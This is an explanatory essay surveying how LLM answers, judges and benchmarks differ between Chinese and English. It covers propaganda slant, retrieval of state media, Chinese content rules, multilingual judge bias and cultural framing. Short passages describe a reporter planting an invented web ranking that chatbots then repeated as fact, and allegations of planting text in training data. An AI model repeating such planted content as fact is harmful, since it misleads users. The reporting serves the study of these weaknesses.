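*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares how DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered the same questions in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. The researchers took 1,200 news stories collected by a Taiwanese platform that tracks online trolls and turned them into general questions without names, places or dates. For example, a story about layoffs at one factory could become a question about the social effects of layoffs. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check the answers for signs of Chinese state propaganda and for negative framing of the United States.

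| Share of answers with the feature | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| State propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| State propaganda, o3-mini-high | 4.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Same, culture questions only, DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Same, culture questions only, o3-mini-high | 4.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Negative framing of the US, DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
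| Negative framing of the US, o3-mini-high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Propaganda in the models' answers depends far more on the language than on the developer. OpenAI does not have to follow Chinese rules, yet its model shows nearly the same pattern as DeepSeek's, so training text is a more likely cause than deliberate policy. Only DeepSeek's answers frame the United States negatively, which suggests a cause specific to that model.

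The rates are low even though GPT-4o labelled an answer as propaganda if it showed a faint sign of any one of five features, such as slogans or one-sided sources. Official slogans are easier to recognise in Chinese than in English paraphrase, which may have widened the gap. GPT-4o agreed with the only human annotator on 93% to 97% of a small sample.

Huang and colleagues stress that propaganda also appears in answers about culture and tourism, particularly DeepSeek's. In simplified Chinese, about 12 of DeepSeek's answers on culture contain propaganda, compared with about 8 of o3-mini-high's. On tourism, the two models have the same rate in simplified Chinese, and o3-mini-high has the higher rate in traditional Chinese.

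In Huang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 received only one propaganda label in English, although it failed all ten of Ko's English questions. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues' questions did not mention China, and an English answer was unlikely to bring it up.

### 1989 and the war with Japan

Few studies have measured how models describe the events most often mentioned in this debate. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 openly censors questions about the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests. A refusal contains no account to compare, and no published study appears to have compared longer English and Chinese accounts of 1989 from models that do answer.

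The most specific claims about the war with Japan come from Chinese state media and concern answers in Japanese. *Japan's use of AI to distort history demands global vigilance* (People's Daily, 2026) alleges that leading models call the fighting that began the full-scale invasion in July 1937 a "Sino-Japanese military conflict" and the Nanjing Massacre the "fall of Nanjing". It accuses Japanese right-wing groups of planting text in training data. *Beijing condemns Tokyo's use of AI to whitewash war crimes* (Feng, 2026), published in the Global Times, another state newspaper, reports that China's Foreign Ministry made the same accusation.

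The accusation comes from one side of the dispute and is weak evidence that anyone manipulated the data. Still, Japanese prompts may plausibly bring out Japanese wording for the same reason that Chinese prompts bring out Chinese wording. Someone could check this by asking a model in Japanese, Chinese and English for accounts of the same events and noting which facts each account includes, such as the killing of prisoners and civilians after the city fell.

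### Answers that draw on the web

State media can also reach an answer without having been in the training data. Many chatbots search the web before answering and add the pages they find to the prompt. This is called retrieval, and it can bring new content into answers within hours. Furuta (2026), in *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか*, recounts an experiment by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, who posted an invented ranking of journalists by skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating it as fact.

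Furuta's article is mainly about *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026), a report from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA). In August 2026, the report put 15 questions about disputes between China and Japan to nine models, asking each question ten times in each of Japanese, English and Chinese. The models had to answer yes or no, explain their answer and give the web addresses of their sources. They gave 3,976 answers and 26,954 addresses in total.

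In Chinese, 33.8% of the answers matched the Chinese government's position, compared with 21.6% in English and 16.8% in Japanese. These averages depend on which models were tested. According to *日本は「土俵にいない」* (Furuta, 2026), an interview with the report's author, Kimi and DeepSeek, the two models from Chinese companies, were above 60% in Chinese. The other seven therefore averaged at most about 26%. Furuta also reports that Claude and Gemini rarely gave such answers.

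*日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* (Chen, 2026) reports that 62.2% of language models' English answers agreed with Beijing that the Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi's view of history shows a revival of militarism. Chinese state outlets such as Xinhua and CGTN were among the most frequent sources, while only 2.2% of the answers cited a Japanese government website. By contrast, on questions such as the ownership of the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu, and the release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, more than 60% of English answers cited Japanese government sites and at most 1% matched Beijing's position.

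Differences in crawler access may explain part of this. Across all the English answers, the models cited Chinese state and party media 690 times and 19 major Japanese news organisations 99 times. Most of the large Japanese newspapers block AI crawlers, as do the public broadcaster NHK and Japan's foreign and defence ministries. China's foreign ministry and Xinhua allow them. State media have less reason to block crawlers because they mainly want to be read, while commercial media need readers to pay or to visit their sites.

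The study cannot show that the cited pages caused the answers. A model may reach its answer from training and then look for sources that support it. The topics also differ in other ways that may affect the answers. The report's author suspects that models tend not to repeat Beijing's position on the Fukushima water because the International Atomic Energy Agency has assessed the release.

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, got more reassuring results when they tested chatbots with questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked these claims and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

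The NPR result is consistent with the Japanese one. NPR used false claims that other sources have refuted, so a chatbot that searches the web can find the refutations. Whether a government's view of history amounts to militarism is a matter of judgement, and a chatbot's answer depends on whose commentary its search returns. An essay on modern history contains both factual claims and judgements, so a chatbot may get the dates and events right but take its interpretation from the side with the most accessible pages.

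### Rules for models built in China

Chinese companies also have to follow rules on what their models may write. In April 2023, the country's internet regulator published strict draft rules covering generative AI from development to public use. By July, seven government bodies had issued a milder version that left more room for innovation, according to *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025). The milder version took effect that August. *中国におけるLLMの安全政策と検閲* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) explains that companies must register their models and meet content requirements similar to those for newspapers. Technical standards and lists of test questions set out these requirements in detail.

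In *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲*, Ito and Takaguchi (2024) measured how often models avoided sensitive questions. They concluded that Chinese developers were trying to make their models politically acceptable as well as improve their scores on ordinary tests. Training on a one-sided corpus leads a model to repeat one side's account, but there is no particular reason it would make the model decline to answer.

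Some refusals come from filters outside the model. When Ko asked Qwen3 Max whether Taiwan is a country, the service returned an error, which suggests that a filter had stopped the request. Running a downloaded copy avoids such filters but not the effects of post-training. Ito and Takaguchi found that some models developed from Chinese ones keep the original models' political traits, so a Japanese or American product can have them too.

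Kimi's answers about Xinjiang are hard to explain by training text alone. When asked in the Japanese study whether serious human rights violations take place there, Kimi denied it in nine of ten Chinese answers, but refused to answer all ten times in Japanese and all ten times in English. Such consistent refusals suggest a rule, applied either in post-training or by a filter, that works differently in Chinese than in the other two languages.

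Chinese content rules are not a plausible explanation for American models' lean in Chinese, which more likely comes from training text or retrieved pages. For China-built models, the effects of the rules and the training text are difficult to separate, because a developer may choose official sources for pretraining to meet the rules' requirement for acceptable answers. Comparing a base model with its finished version in both languages would show how much post-training adds.

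### What the slant means for history

An answer more favourable to China is not necessarily less accurate. The audits by Waight and colleagues compared pairs of answers on how positive they were about China, not on whether they were correct. If an English answer leaves out the rise in life expectancy under Mao and the Chinese one leaves out the famine of 1959 to 1961, the Chinese answer is more favourable, but both are incomplete. The Japanese report also warns that matching Beijing's position does not make an answer wrong. To find out whether a slant harms accuracy, researchers would need to check each answer for errors and omissions.

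English is not a neutral baseline either. In the comparison of countries, models portrayed some of those with the freest press slightly less favorably in their own language than in English. Waight and colleagues cite research showing that competition between media can increase the demand for negative news. For the same reason, English-language coverage of China may be more critical than the facts warrant. The results across countries held up when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the baseline instead. But the audit of answers about China compared only Chinese with English, so it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

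Earlier history is probably less affected. In CulturaX, documents that mention football or the weather matched state-coordinated media at about the overall rate of 1.64%, far below the rates for political terms. Nobody appears to have measured the rate for texts on the imperial examinations or Song poetry, but the state has less reason to script coverage of those subjects.

The exceptions are periods that matter to present-day claims. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on Ko's questions included the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times", although the Qing dynasty took control of the island only in 1683. Accounts of Qing rule in Taiwan, Tibet or Xinjiang are therefore more likely to be slanted than accounts of the imperial examinations in the same period.

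## How evaluation can create or hide a gap

Many of the gaps in the earlier sections were measured by having a language model grade the answers. If that model grades Chinese differently from English, equally good texts can get different scores, and texts of different quality can get the same score. Evaluation can also help cause a gap, because developers use test results to decide what to improve. If nobody tests a model's Chinese history essays, their faults can persist from one version to the next.

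### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge receives grading instructions, the user's request and one or more answers. In pointwise grading, it gives each answer a score, for example from 1 to 5. In pairwise grading, it chooses the better of two answers. LLM judges cost much less than human graders, but they tend to favour long answers and answers they generated themselves. The order of two answers can also change the verdict, so researchers often show the judge each pair in both orders.

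A judge that reads Chinese less well than English may miss errors in Chinese that it would catch in English. A judge that reads both languages well may still score one more generously. Suppose it adds 0.3 points to every Chinese answer. The better of two Chinese answers still scores higher, so the usual check, which counts how often the judge and people prefer the same answer, would not detect the added points. But every Chinese answer would gain 0.3 points relative to its English counterpart.

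### The same answers in two languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts using English requests and answers professionally translated into 22 other languages. Four judges scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table averages their scores over four kinds of task, including open conversation and safety.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Difference |
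|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 3.84 | 4.07 | +0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.28 | 3.46 | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.97 | 3.14 | +0.17 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 2.92 | 2.67 | −0.25 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.33 | +0.08 |

On average, the judges seem to treat the two languages almost equally, but each one favours one of them. Three favour Chinese, while M-Prometheus, the only one whose developers trained it specifically to grade in many languages, favours English. Replacing M-Prometheus with Aya would move the gap between identical texts by almost half a point.

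Across all 23 languages, judges tended to be more generous in languages with less online text. To find out why, Zhou, Resck and colleagues split each score into parts:

score = f(x) + β × NLL + b(language) + ε

Here f(x) is the score the content deserves, and ε is random variation. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how improbable the text is under a model, and b is a fixed bonus or penalty for the language. Languages with less probable texts got higher scores (rank correlation 0.81), as if uncertainty raised the graders' scores. But language still affected scores after accounting for NLL, and within a single language, less probable texts did not consistently score higher. English and Chinese both have plenty of text, which fits the small average difference between their scores.

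Apart from a shift in scale, a judge may also fail to pick the right answer after translation. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested this with 419 pairs of English answers in which one answer clearly follows the instructions better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the pairs into Chinese, and four judges saw every pair in both languages and both orders.

| Judge | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese | Verdict changed |
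|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% |

All four judges did worse in Chinese, although some verdicts improved. For GPT-4.1 Mini, about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

Chinese itself may not explain all of these changes. Claude also changed its verdict on 13.6% of the English pairs when the answers swapped places, so small changes in presentation can alter its verdicts even without translation. The experiment did not test reworded English pairs, which would have shown how much of the effect is specific to Chinese. The translation may also have repaired some mistakes in the weaker answers, leaving no clear winner. Yin told the translating model to preserve every error, and excluding 19 suspicious items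 from the analysis lowered the rates of change only slightly. However, the program that flagged these items looked for missing text and changed numbers, so it would have missed subtle repairs.

### Comparing an English answer with a Chinese one

Judges can still favor one language when they see both versions side by side. When Yin's judges compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. In the rest, they chose the Chinese version more often. Claude preferred Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%.

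Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, report the opposite tendency. They gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, one correct and one incorrect answer to an exam question, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 languages. They then measured the preference for English:

preference for English = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

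With the question in English, most judges had a positive score. A difference in design could explain the disagreement. Yin's answers were equally good, and the judges could call a tie. In the exam test, the judges had to choose, and a judge that doesn't know the answer may choose by language. Familiarity with the text doesn't fully explain the preference for English. In comparisons between English and Chinese, M-Prometheus leaned towards English even when it assigned both answers the same probability.

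When both answers were in the same language, the judges lost more accuracy outside English in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. This result is more worrying for history, but it covers all 14 languages, so the size of the effect in Chinese history is unknown.

Newer judges are more consistent across languages on questions with a definite answer. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as it did in English 97.8% of the time, averaged across 22 languages. The figure was 93.4% for Jev, a cheaper judge, and 85.7% for a Qwen model.

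These percentages look much better than the result of Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, who tested five older judges in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

P is the observed agreement between languages. All the answers in this test were correct, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them, which makes agreement by chance very high. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions, yet its kappa was 0.14. These figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. A low kappa therefore exaggerates the inconsistency in such cases, and the older and newer results are not directly comparable. Neither study tested essays, where a judge has to weigh many strengths and faults.

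### Stories about China

*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to cultural writing because people and an LLM judge graded the same stories. The researchers first had GPT-4o build a cultural knowledge graph, a network of everyday actions linked by if-then statements. A chain of these links might lead from a marriage proposal to the wedding. GPT-4o produced separate graphs in English and the local language for China and three other countries, and an English graph for England.

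Native speakers judged 81% of the English statements about China to be specific to Chinese culture, but only 59% of the Chinese ones. They judged similar shares correct, 87% in English and 85% in Chinese. The English chains were also more coherent. Tonga and colleagues conclude that models express cultural knowledge better in English, but the stories do not fully support that conclusion.

Three small models wrote short stories about daily life in China, in English and in Chinese. Two people rated each story from 1 to 10 for cultural relevance, fluency and coherence, and GPT-4o graded the stories on the same criteria. Without help from the graph, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.6 for coherence in English and 3.4 in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.9 in English and 8.2 in Chinese, and Gemma-2-9B scored 7.7 and 7.9, so both wrote Chinese stories at least as coherent as their English ones. Qwen's stories were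 also more culturally relevant in Chinese, at 7.7 compared with 7.0 in English.

Adding a chain from the knowledge graph to the prompt raised coherence by 0.6 to 1.0 points for all three models in English. In Chinese, it raised coherence by 0.4 points for Llama but lowered it by 0.3 for Qwen and 0.7 for Gemma.

The next table shows the correlations between the graders' scores. A value of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

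| Graders and language of the stories | Cultural relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and people, Chinese | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o and people, English | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The two people, Chinese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The two people, English | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Tonga and colleagues suggest that the English ratings depend more on taste, since readers differ in whether they prefer plain prose or elaborate descriptions. They add that expressions tied to a tradition can lose nuance in English.

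The range of story quality probably also affects how closely GPT-4o's scores correlate with people's. Graders can easily agree that Llama's Chinese stories are much worse than the others. In English, the three models' average coherence scores are within 0.3 points of each other, so any correlation depends on fine distinctions between stories. The stories about Egypt fit this explanation. In Arabic, average coherence ranged from 1.9 to 5.1, and GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.9. In English, the averages ranged only from 8.4 to 8.8, and the correlation was −0.1.

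A high correlation within Chinese also does not make Chinese and English scores comparable. The coherence scores from another test show this. In that test, the models received facts from Mango, an existing collection of cultural knowledge.

| Model | People, English | People, Chinese | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
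| Gemma-2-9B | 7.8 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

GPT-4o correctly ranked Llama last in Chinese. But people rated Llama's English stories 4.6 points higher than its Chinese ones, while GPT-4o rated the English stories 1.1 points lower. For Qwen and Gemma, people saw almost no difference between the languages, while GPT-4o rated the Chinese stories more than 2 points higher. A study that used only GPT-4o's ratings would have reversed the gap for Llama and reported gaps for Qwen and Gemma that people barely saw.

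### A swap test

Translation can help separate the quality of an essay's content from the effect of the language in which a judge reads it. A researcher asks a model for the same essay in English and in Chinese, translates each into the other language, and has one judge score all four texts. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Content | Presented in English | Presented in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
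| From the English essay | 4.2 (original) | 4.0 (translation) |
| From the Chinese essay | 3.9 (translation) | 3.8 (original) |

The raw gap between the two originals is 4.2 − 3.8 = 0.4. Reading down a column compares different content in the same language, and reading across a row compares the same content in different languages:

content effect = ½ × [(4.2 − 3.9) + (4.0 − 3.8)] = 0.25

language effect = ½ × [(4.2 − 4.0) + (3.9 − 3.8)] = 0.15

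On average, content accounts for 0.25 of the raw gap of 0.40, and the language of presentation accounts for 0.15. These two averages always add up to the raw gap.

The calculation assumes that translation changes nothing except the language. In practice, a translator may garble an official title, smooth a clumsy paragraph or silently change a wrong date for the end of the examinations to 1905. Let t_C be the resulting change in score for translation into Chinese, and t_E the change for translation into English. Then:

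measured content effect = true content effect + ½ × (t_C − t_E)

measured language effect = true language effect − ½ × (t_C − t_E)

If translation lowers scores equally in both directions, the effects cancel out. But if translation into Chinese lowers scores by 0.2 points and translation into English doesn't change them, the true effects in the example are 0.35 for content and 0.05 for language. Anyone relying on the test would then attribute the translator's mistakes to the judge. The error would be the same size if translation into English added polish that raised scores by 0.2 points and translation into Chinese didn't change them.

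Translating a text into the other language and back, a common check, helps only partly here. It measures the combined effect of the two translations, but the error in the test depends on the difference between their effects. To measure that difference, bilingual readers would have to compare each translation with its original and check whether it kept the original's mistakes.

The swap test also works better for facts and organisation than for style. When someone translates a stiff Chinese essay, the judge reads the translator's sentences instead of the model's. The judge studies by Yin and the two Zhou teams translated only from English, so none provides all four scores.

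### Translated and native tests

Tests with fixed answers avoid much of the trouble with judges, but the choice of questions can hide a gap too. Four well-known tests take different approaches:

| Test | Origin of the questions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | English questions in translation | One of four options |
| INCLUDE | Local exams in many languages | One of four options |
| CMMLU | Questions in Chinese on Chinese and general subjects | One of four options |
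| Chinese SimpleQA | Questions in Chinese | One short fact |

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) created Global-MMLU to address cultural and linguistic bias in testing. It puts the same questions to a model in every language, which makes it useful for measuring general ability in Chinese. But the original MMLU has separate subjects for American and European history and none for Chinese history, and a question about American contract law still tests knowledge of American law after it is translated.

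Translation can also make a question harder or easier, for example by replacing the Chinese names of dynasties and festivals with English ones. It can lose wordplay or the tone of a quotation.

Native tests ask about subjects that matter to Chinese users, in the language Chinese authors use, but they have no matching English version. If a model scores 85% on MMLU and 80% on CMMLU, the difference could come from the language, the subjects or the difficulty of the questions. INCLUDE has the same limitation, since its questions come from different exams in each language. Translating a native test into English to get a direct comparison brings back the translation problem in the other direction.

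None of the four tests requires an essay, in which a model has to select facts and connect them. Even Chinese SimpleQA, which is not multiple-choice, tests only one fact per question.

Small models can be much better at recalling facts than at writing. Llama-3.1-8B scored well above chance on CMMLU, but people gave its Chinese stories very low marks for coherence.

### What developers improve and report

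Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the changes that raise test scores. Jiang and colleagues, for example, improved a Qwen model's results on Global-MMLU and on mathematical word problems by adding translated science text. Neither test measures whether the model's Chinese prose became stiffer, so a team that relied on such scores might adopt a change that improves exam results but makes the model's essays worse.

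Judges can affect a model more directly when developers use them in post-training. GPT-4.1 Mini failed to pick the better answer in 28% of Yin's Chinese comparisons and 22% of the English ones. A developer who used a similar judge to choose training examples would get less reliable choices in Chinese.

Generous scoring can also cause harm. Developers often use reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, to filter examples or guide training. Zhou, Resck and colleagues also tested four reward models, which on average gave English the lowest scores of all 23 languages and Chinese slightly higher ones. If both languages had the same passing score, slightly weaker Chinese examples could get through. The effect can be large in other languages, and one reward model passed 23% of the English answers in a safety test but 67% of the Ukrainian versions. Adjusting the passing score for each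 language reduced such differences by 61% on average. No published study appears to have measured how much these grading errors contribute to the gap in finished models.

Developers' reports contain little information about Chinese writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, states that "output quality varies by language". It gives no separate score for Chinese on Global-MMLU, only an average of 94.0% across 42 languages. Its one multilingual test of cultural knowledge covers ten Indian languages and English. Mandarin is one of seven languages in the tests of harmful and harmless requests, but Anthropic combines the results across languages. The card lists no test of cultural or historical writing in Chinese. The opening safety chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report results for different kinds of risk but give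 no separate figures for each language.

Anthropic's separate web page with scores by language fills part of this gap, but only for exam questions. An average across many languages can hide a serious problem in one of them. If a model's Chinese score fell by 10 points and nothing else changed, a 42-language average would fall by only 0.24 points. Fable 5.1's average was 0.4 points higher than that of its predecessor, Fable 5. The average could have risen that much despite a 10-point drop in Chinese if the other 41 languages had improved by about 0.7 points each.

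## Cultural framing, fairness and what deployers can do

Two accounts of an event can contain the same correct facts but explain it differently. One may blame a ruler's character, while the other blames the circumstances. Some studies find such differences between a model's English and Chinese answers. A deployer, meaning any organisation that offers a model to its own users, has to decide which differences are faults and which are useful.

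### Psychological tests in two languages

The best-known evidence is "Cultural tendencies in generative AI", a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Doris Zhang. They gave psychological tests designed for people to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. For each test, they collected 100 answers in English and 100 in Chinese, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025).

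Some tests measured social orientation, which is whether a person puts personal goals first (independent) or the group first (interdependent). According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". They also chose between pairs of circles to show how close a person is to family or colleagues, where more overlap meant a closer tie.

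Other tests measured cognitive style, which is analytic if a person relies on formal logic and looks at things separately, and holistic if context and intuition count for more. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes three of them:

- Attribution. The model read about someone's behaviour and rated how far personality or the situation explained it.
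- Logic. The model judged arguments that are valid but absurd. One starts from the premises that everything made of plants is healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants, and concludes that cigarettes are healthy.
- Change. The model estimated how likely it was that two fighting kindergarten children would become lovers as adults.

In Chinese, both models chose circles with more overlap, gave more weight to the situation, rejected more of the absurd arguments and expected more change. The researchers told Dolan that the differences were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science.

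The team also asked for advice on choosing between two insurance slogans, "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." and one that began "Your family's future, your promise." GPT tended to recommend the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. When an English prompt told the models to answer as an average person born and living in China, their answers to the psychological tests moved close to those they gave in Chinese.

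Asking one question 100 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but not whether the result holds for other questions. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that the earlier study used only 4 to 12 items per task and did not release them. They wrote four new tests with 30 to 60 items each and ran them on eight newer models. The prompt language had no overall effect, but it affected GPT-4.1's answers in two of the four tests. It had no effect on Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 or Grok 4 in any test.

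Sun and Wang changed the attribution test from the original study. They told every model to answer as an average Chinese person, in both languages. A similar instruction had made English answers resemble Chinese ones in the original study, so it could hide an effect of the language. They also made the models justify each rating. The original result may therefore have disappeared because the models were newer or because the test was different.

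In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 in English and Chinese on eight tasks, some with pictures. Of the 18 measures, the effect of prompt language matched studies of people on 8, contradicted them on 7 and was absent on 3. For instance, English prompts led the models to describe more of a picture's background, a habit that psychologists associate with East Asia. The effect of the developer's country was no closer to the human findings, matching them on 7 measures and contradicting them on 9.

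The evidence is strongest for attribution. Chinese prompts shifted it in the expected direction in Hu and colleagues' study, and the prompt language also affected three of Sun and Wang's models in their test of it. Attribution is also the trait most relevant to history. A Chinese essay on the fall of the Ming in 1644 might dwell on famine and a shortage of silver, while an English one might dwell on the last emperor's distrust of his ministers. This is only a guess, because none of the three studies looked at historical writing.

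### Advice in six languages

Jain and Chopra used everyday requests instead of psychological tests. They wrote 20 questions on subjects such as health, money and study, based on real ChatGPT conversations, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate them from English into Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Five models answered each question ten times in each language: Qwen3-14B, two sizes of Aya from the Canadian company Cohere, Magistral from the French company Mistral, and the Indian model Sarvam-m.

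An LLM judge, Cohere's Command A, scored the answers from 1 to 5. All five models scored best in English. Chinese and Portuguese were also in the higher-scoring group, while answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse.

Jain and Chopra checked the judge with a version of the swap test between Hindi and English. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, so the content of the Hindi answers was probably worse. They did not repeat this for Chinese, and some judges add or subtract about a fifth of a point for identical Chinese texts, so a small English lead over Chinese could come from the judge. They also did not have people rate the answers. They chose the judge's instructions by how well it could identify the quality level that another model had been told to write at.

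The judge could usually match even translated answers to the culture of the original language, but its instructions were to look for idioms and linguistic patterns as well as values, so it may sometimes have recognised Chinese phrasing instead of Chinese advice. The questions also contained some cultural cues. One about buying a house gives the price in lakhs, the Indian unit of 100,000.

The same researchers also tested factual knowledge with more than 750 questions from CulturalBench, covering 29 regions. Qwen3-14B answered them in all six languages, and its accuracy on questions about a given country varied with the language far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.00000001). Adding random character strings to the questions produced no comparable differences (p = 0.80), so general sensitivity to small changes in the prompt probably doesn't explain the variation. The translations may still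 have made some questions harder.

*CulturALL* (2026), a test of practical tasks in 14 languages, provides similar evidence. Accuracy was 36.4% when the questions were translated into English, about 8 points lower than with the originals.

### Three standards of fairness

Jain and Chopra argue that nobody should get worse answers because of the language they use. Other researchers start from different ideas of what users are owed, and three standards run through their work:

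1. Equal quality. A Chinese answer should be as accurate, complete and well written as an English one.
2. Equal access to facts. If a model can state a fact in one language, it should be able to state it in every other.
3. Cultural fit. An answer should suit the circumstances and customs of the person asking.

A model can meet the first standard but fail the second. It might answer 60% of questions correctly in each language but get different questions right in English than in Chinese. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) raise this possibility in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*.

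The third standard raises the question of how a model should determine a user's culture. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, treat the language of the question as a cue. They argue that a model should give the same figure for the share of water in the human body in every language, but should not default to 911 as the emergency number. Resck and colleagues look at users who have stated who they are. They consider it a failure to follow instructions if a model answers a British user with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. The two positions are compatible if models rely on language only when users have given no other information.

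Making a model's answers agree across languages does not guarantee that they suit the user's culture. Resck and colleagues note that a model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language would still be consistent.

Han and colleagues measured how far the second and third standards conflict. They applied four methods of sharing knowledge between languages to Google's Gemma 3 12B and tested it in six languages, including Chinese. The two strongest methods raised accuracy on general exam questions by an average of 2.3 and 1.9 points. All four lowered accuracy on BLEnD's questions about everyday life, by as much as 3.4 points on average, when the researchers removed country names from the questions. Some of the milder methods also lowered exam scores in Chinese and Korean, so users of those languages could get worse answers to both kinds of question.

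The model still had some of the local knowledge. Han and colleagues recovered part of it by steering the hidden states towards English in layer 20 of 48 and towards the local culture in layer 28. This improved both kinds of score but did not eliminate the trade-off.

Their test applies one version of the third standard. It scores the model's answers to questions in Chinese against answers from China, even though a Chinese speaker in Toronto may want to know about Canada. Part of the measured loss is therefore a decline in the model's ability to guess a country from a language.

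### A museum label, a school text and family advice

The table applies the standards to three invented cases.

| Standard | Museum label for a Qing examination paper | School text on the start of the Korean War | Advice on supporting an elderly parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Both labels are correct and easy to read | Both texts are accurate and complete | Both answers are practical and safe |
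| Equal access to facts | The same date, author and history of ownership | The same account of who attacked and when | The same knowledge of each country's law |
| Cultural fit | Only the English label explains the degrees | Each text builds on what its pupils already know | The answer fits the user's home country and family |

On the museum label, the standards conflict mainly because space is limited. If each label has room for 60 words, explaining the *jinshi* degree in the English version leaves less room for other facts. A curator can list the facts that both labels must contain and let the rest vary. That list should include how the museum got the paper. If foreign soldiers looted it from Beijing in 1900, visitors should be able to learn this from either label.

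The school text creates a sharper conflict. Soviet documents released in the 1990s show that Stalin approved the North Korean attack of 25 June 1950. Mainland Chinese textbooks commonly say only that a civil war broke out, and they call China's part in it the War to Resist US Aggression and Aid Korea. A text that fully follows this syllabus would leave out who attacked, but a pupil with an exam the next day may want that text. An English text can leave out just as much, such as the fact that forces under American command were advancing towards the Chinese border when China entered the war.

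In a case like this, equal access to facts should come first. The text can then explain which names and interpretations each country's schools use, so the pupil knows both what the examiner expects and what the documents show. Content rules in mainland China may prevent providers there from offering such a text.

Cultural fit matters most in family advice, but the prompt language doesn't reliably show which country's laws or norms apply to the user. Mainland Chinese law obliges adult children to support parents who cannot support themselves, while English law has no such duty. A user in Manchester who asks in Chinese needs the English rule. If the slogan result carries over to family matters, this user would get advice that leans towards the family, while the same question in English would get an answer more focused on personal peace of mind. Either answer may be reasonable, but the user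 cannot see that the language influenced it.

According to MIT Sloan, Lu Doris Zhang warns that people in Singapore and Malaysia who use AI in English may absorb individualistic values from mostly American training text. A good answer to the question about the parent would include a question about where the family lives before any explanation of legal duties, and would present both the parent's needs and the child's as things to weigh.

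### Who reads the Chinese answer

"The Chinese user" covers people with very different needs, and one Chinese answer cannot suit them all.

| Reader | Usual characters | What a standard Chinese answer may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Simplified | Official wording where the reader wants an independent account |
| Taiwan | Traditional | Mainland vocabulary and Beijing's terms for Taiwan's status |
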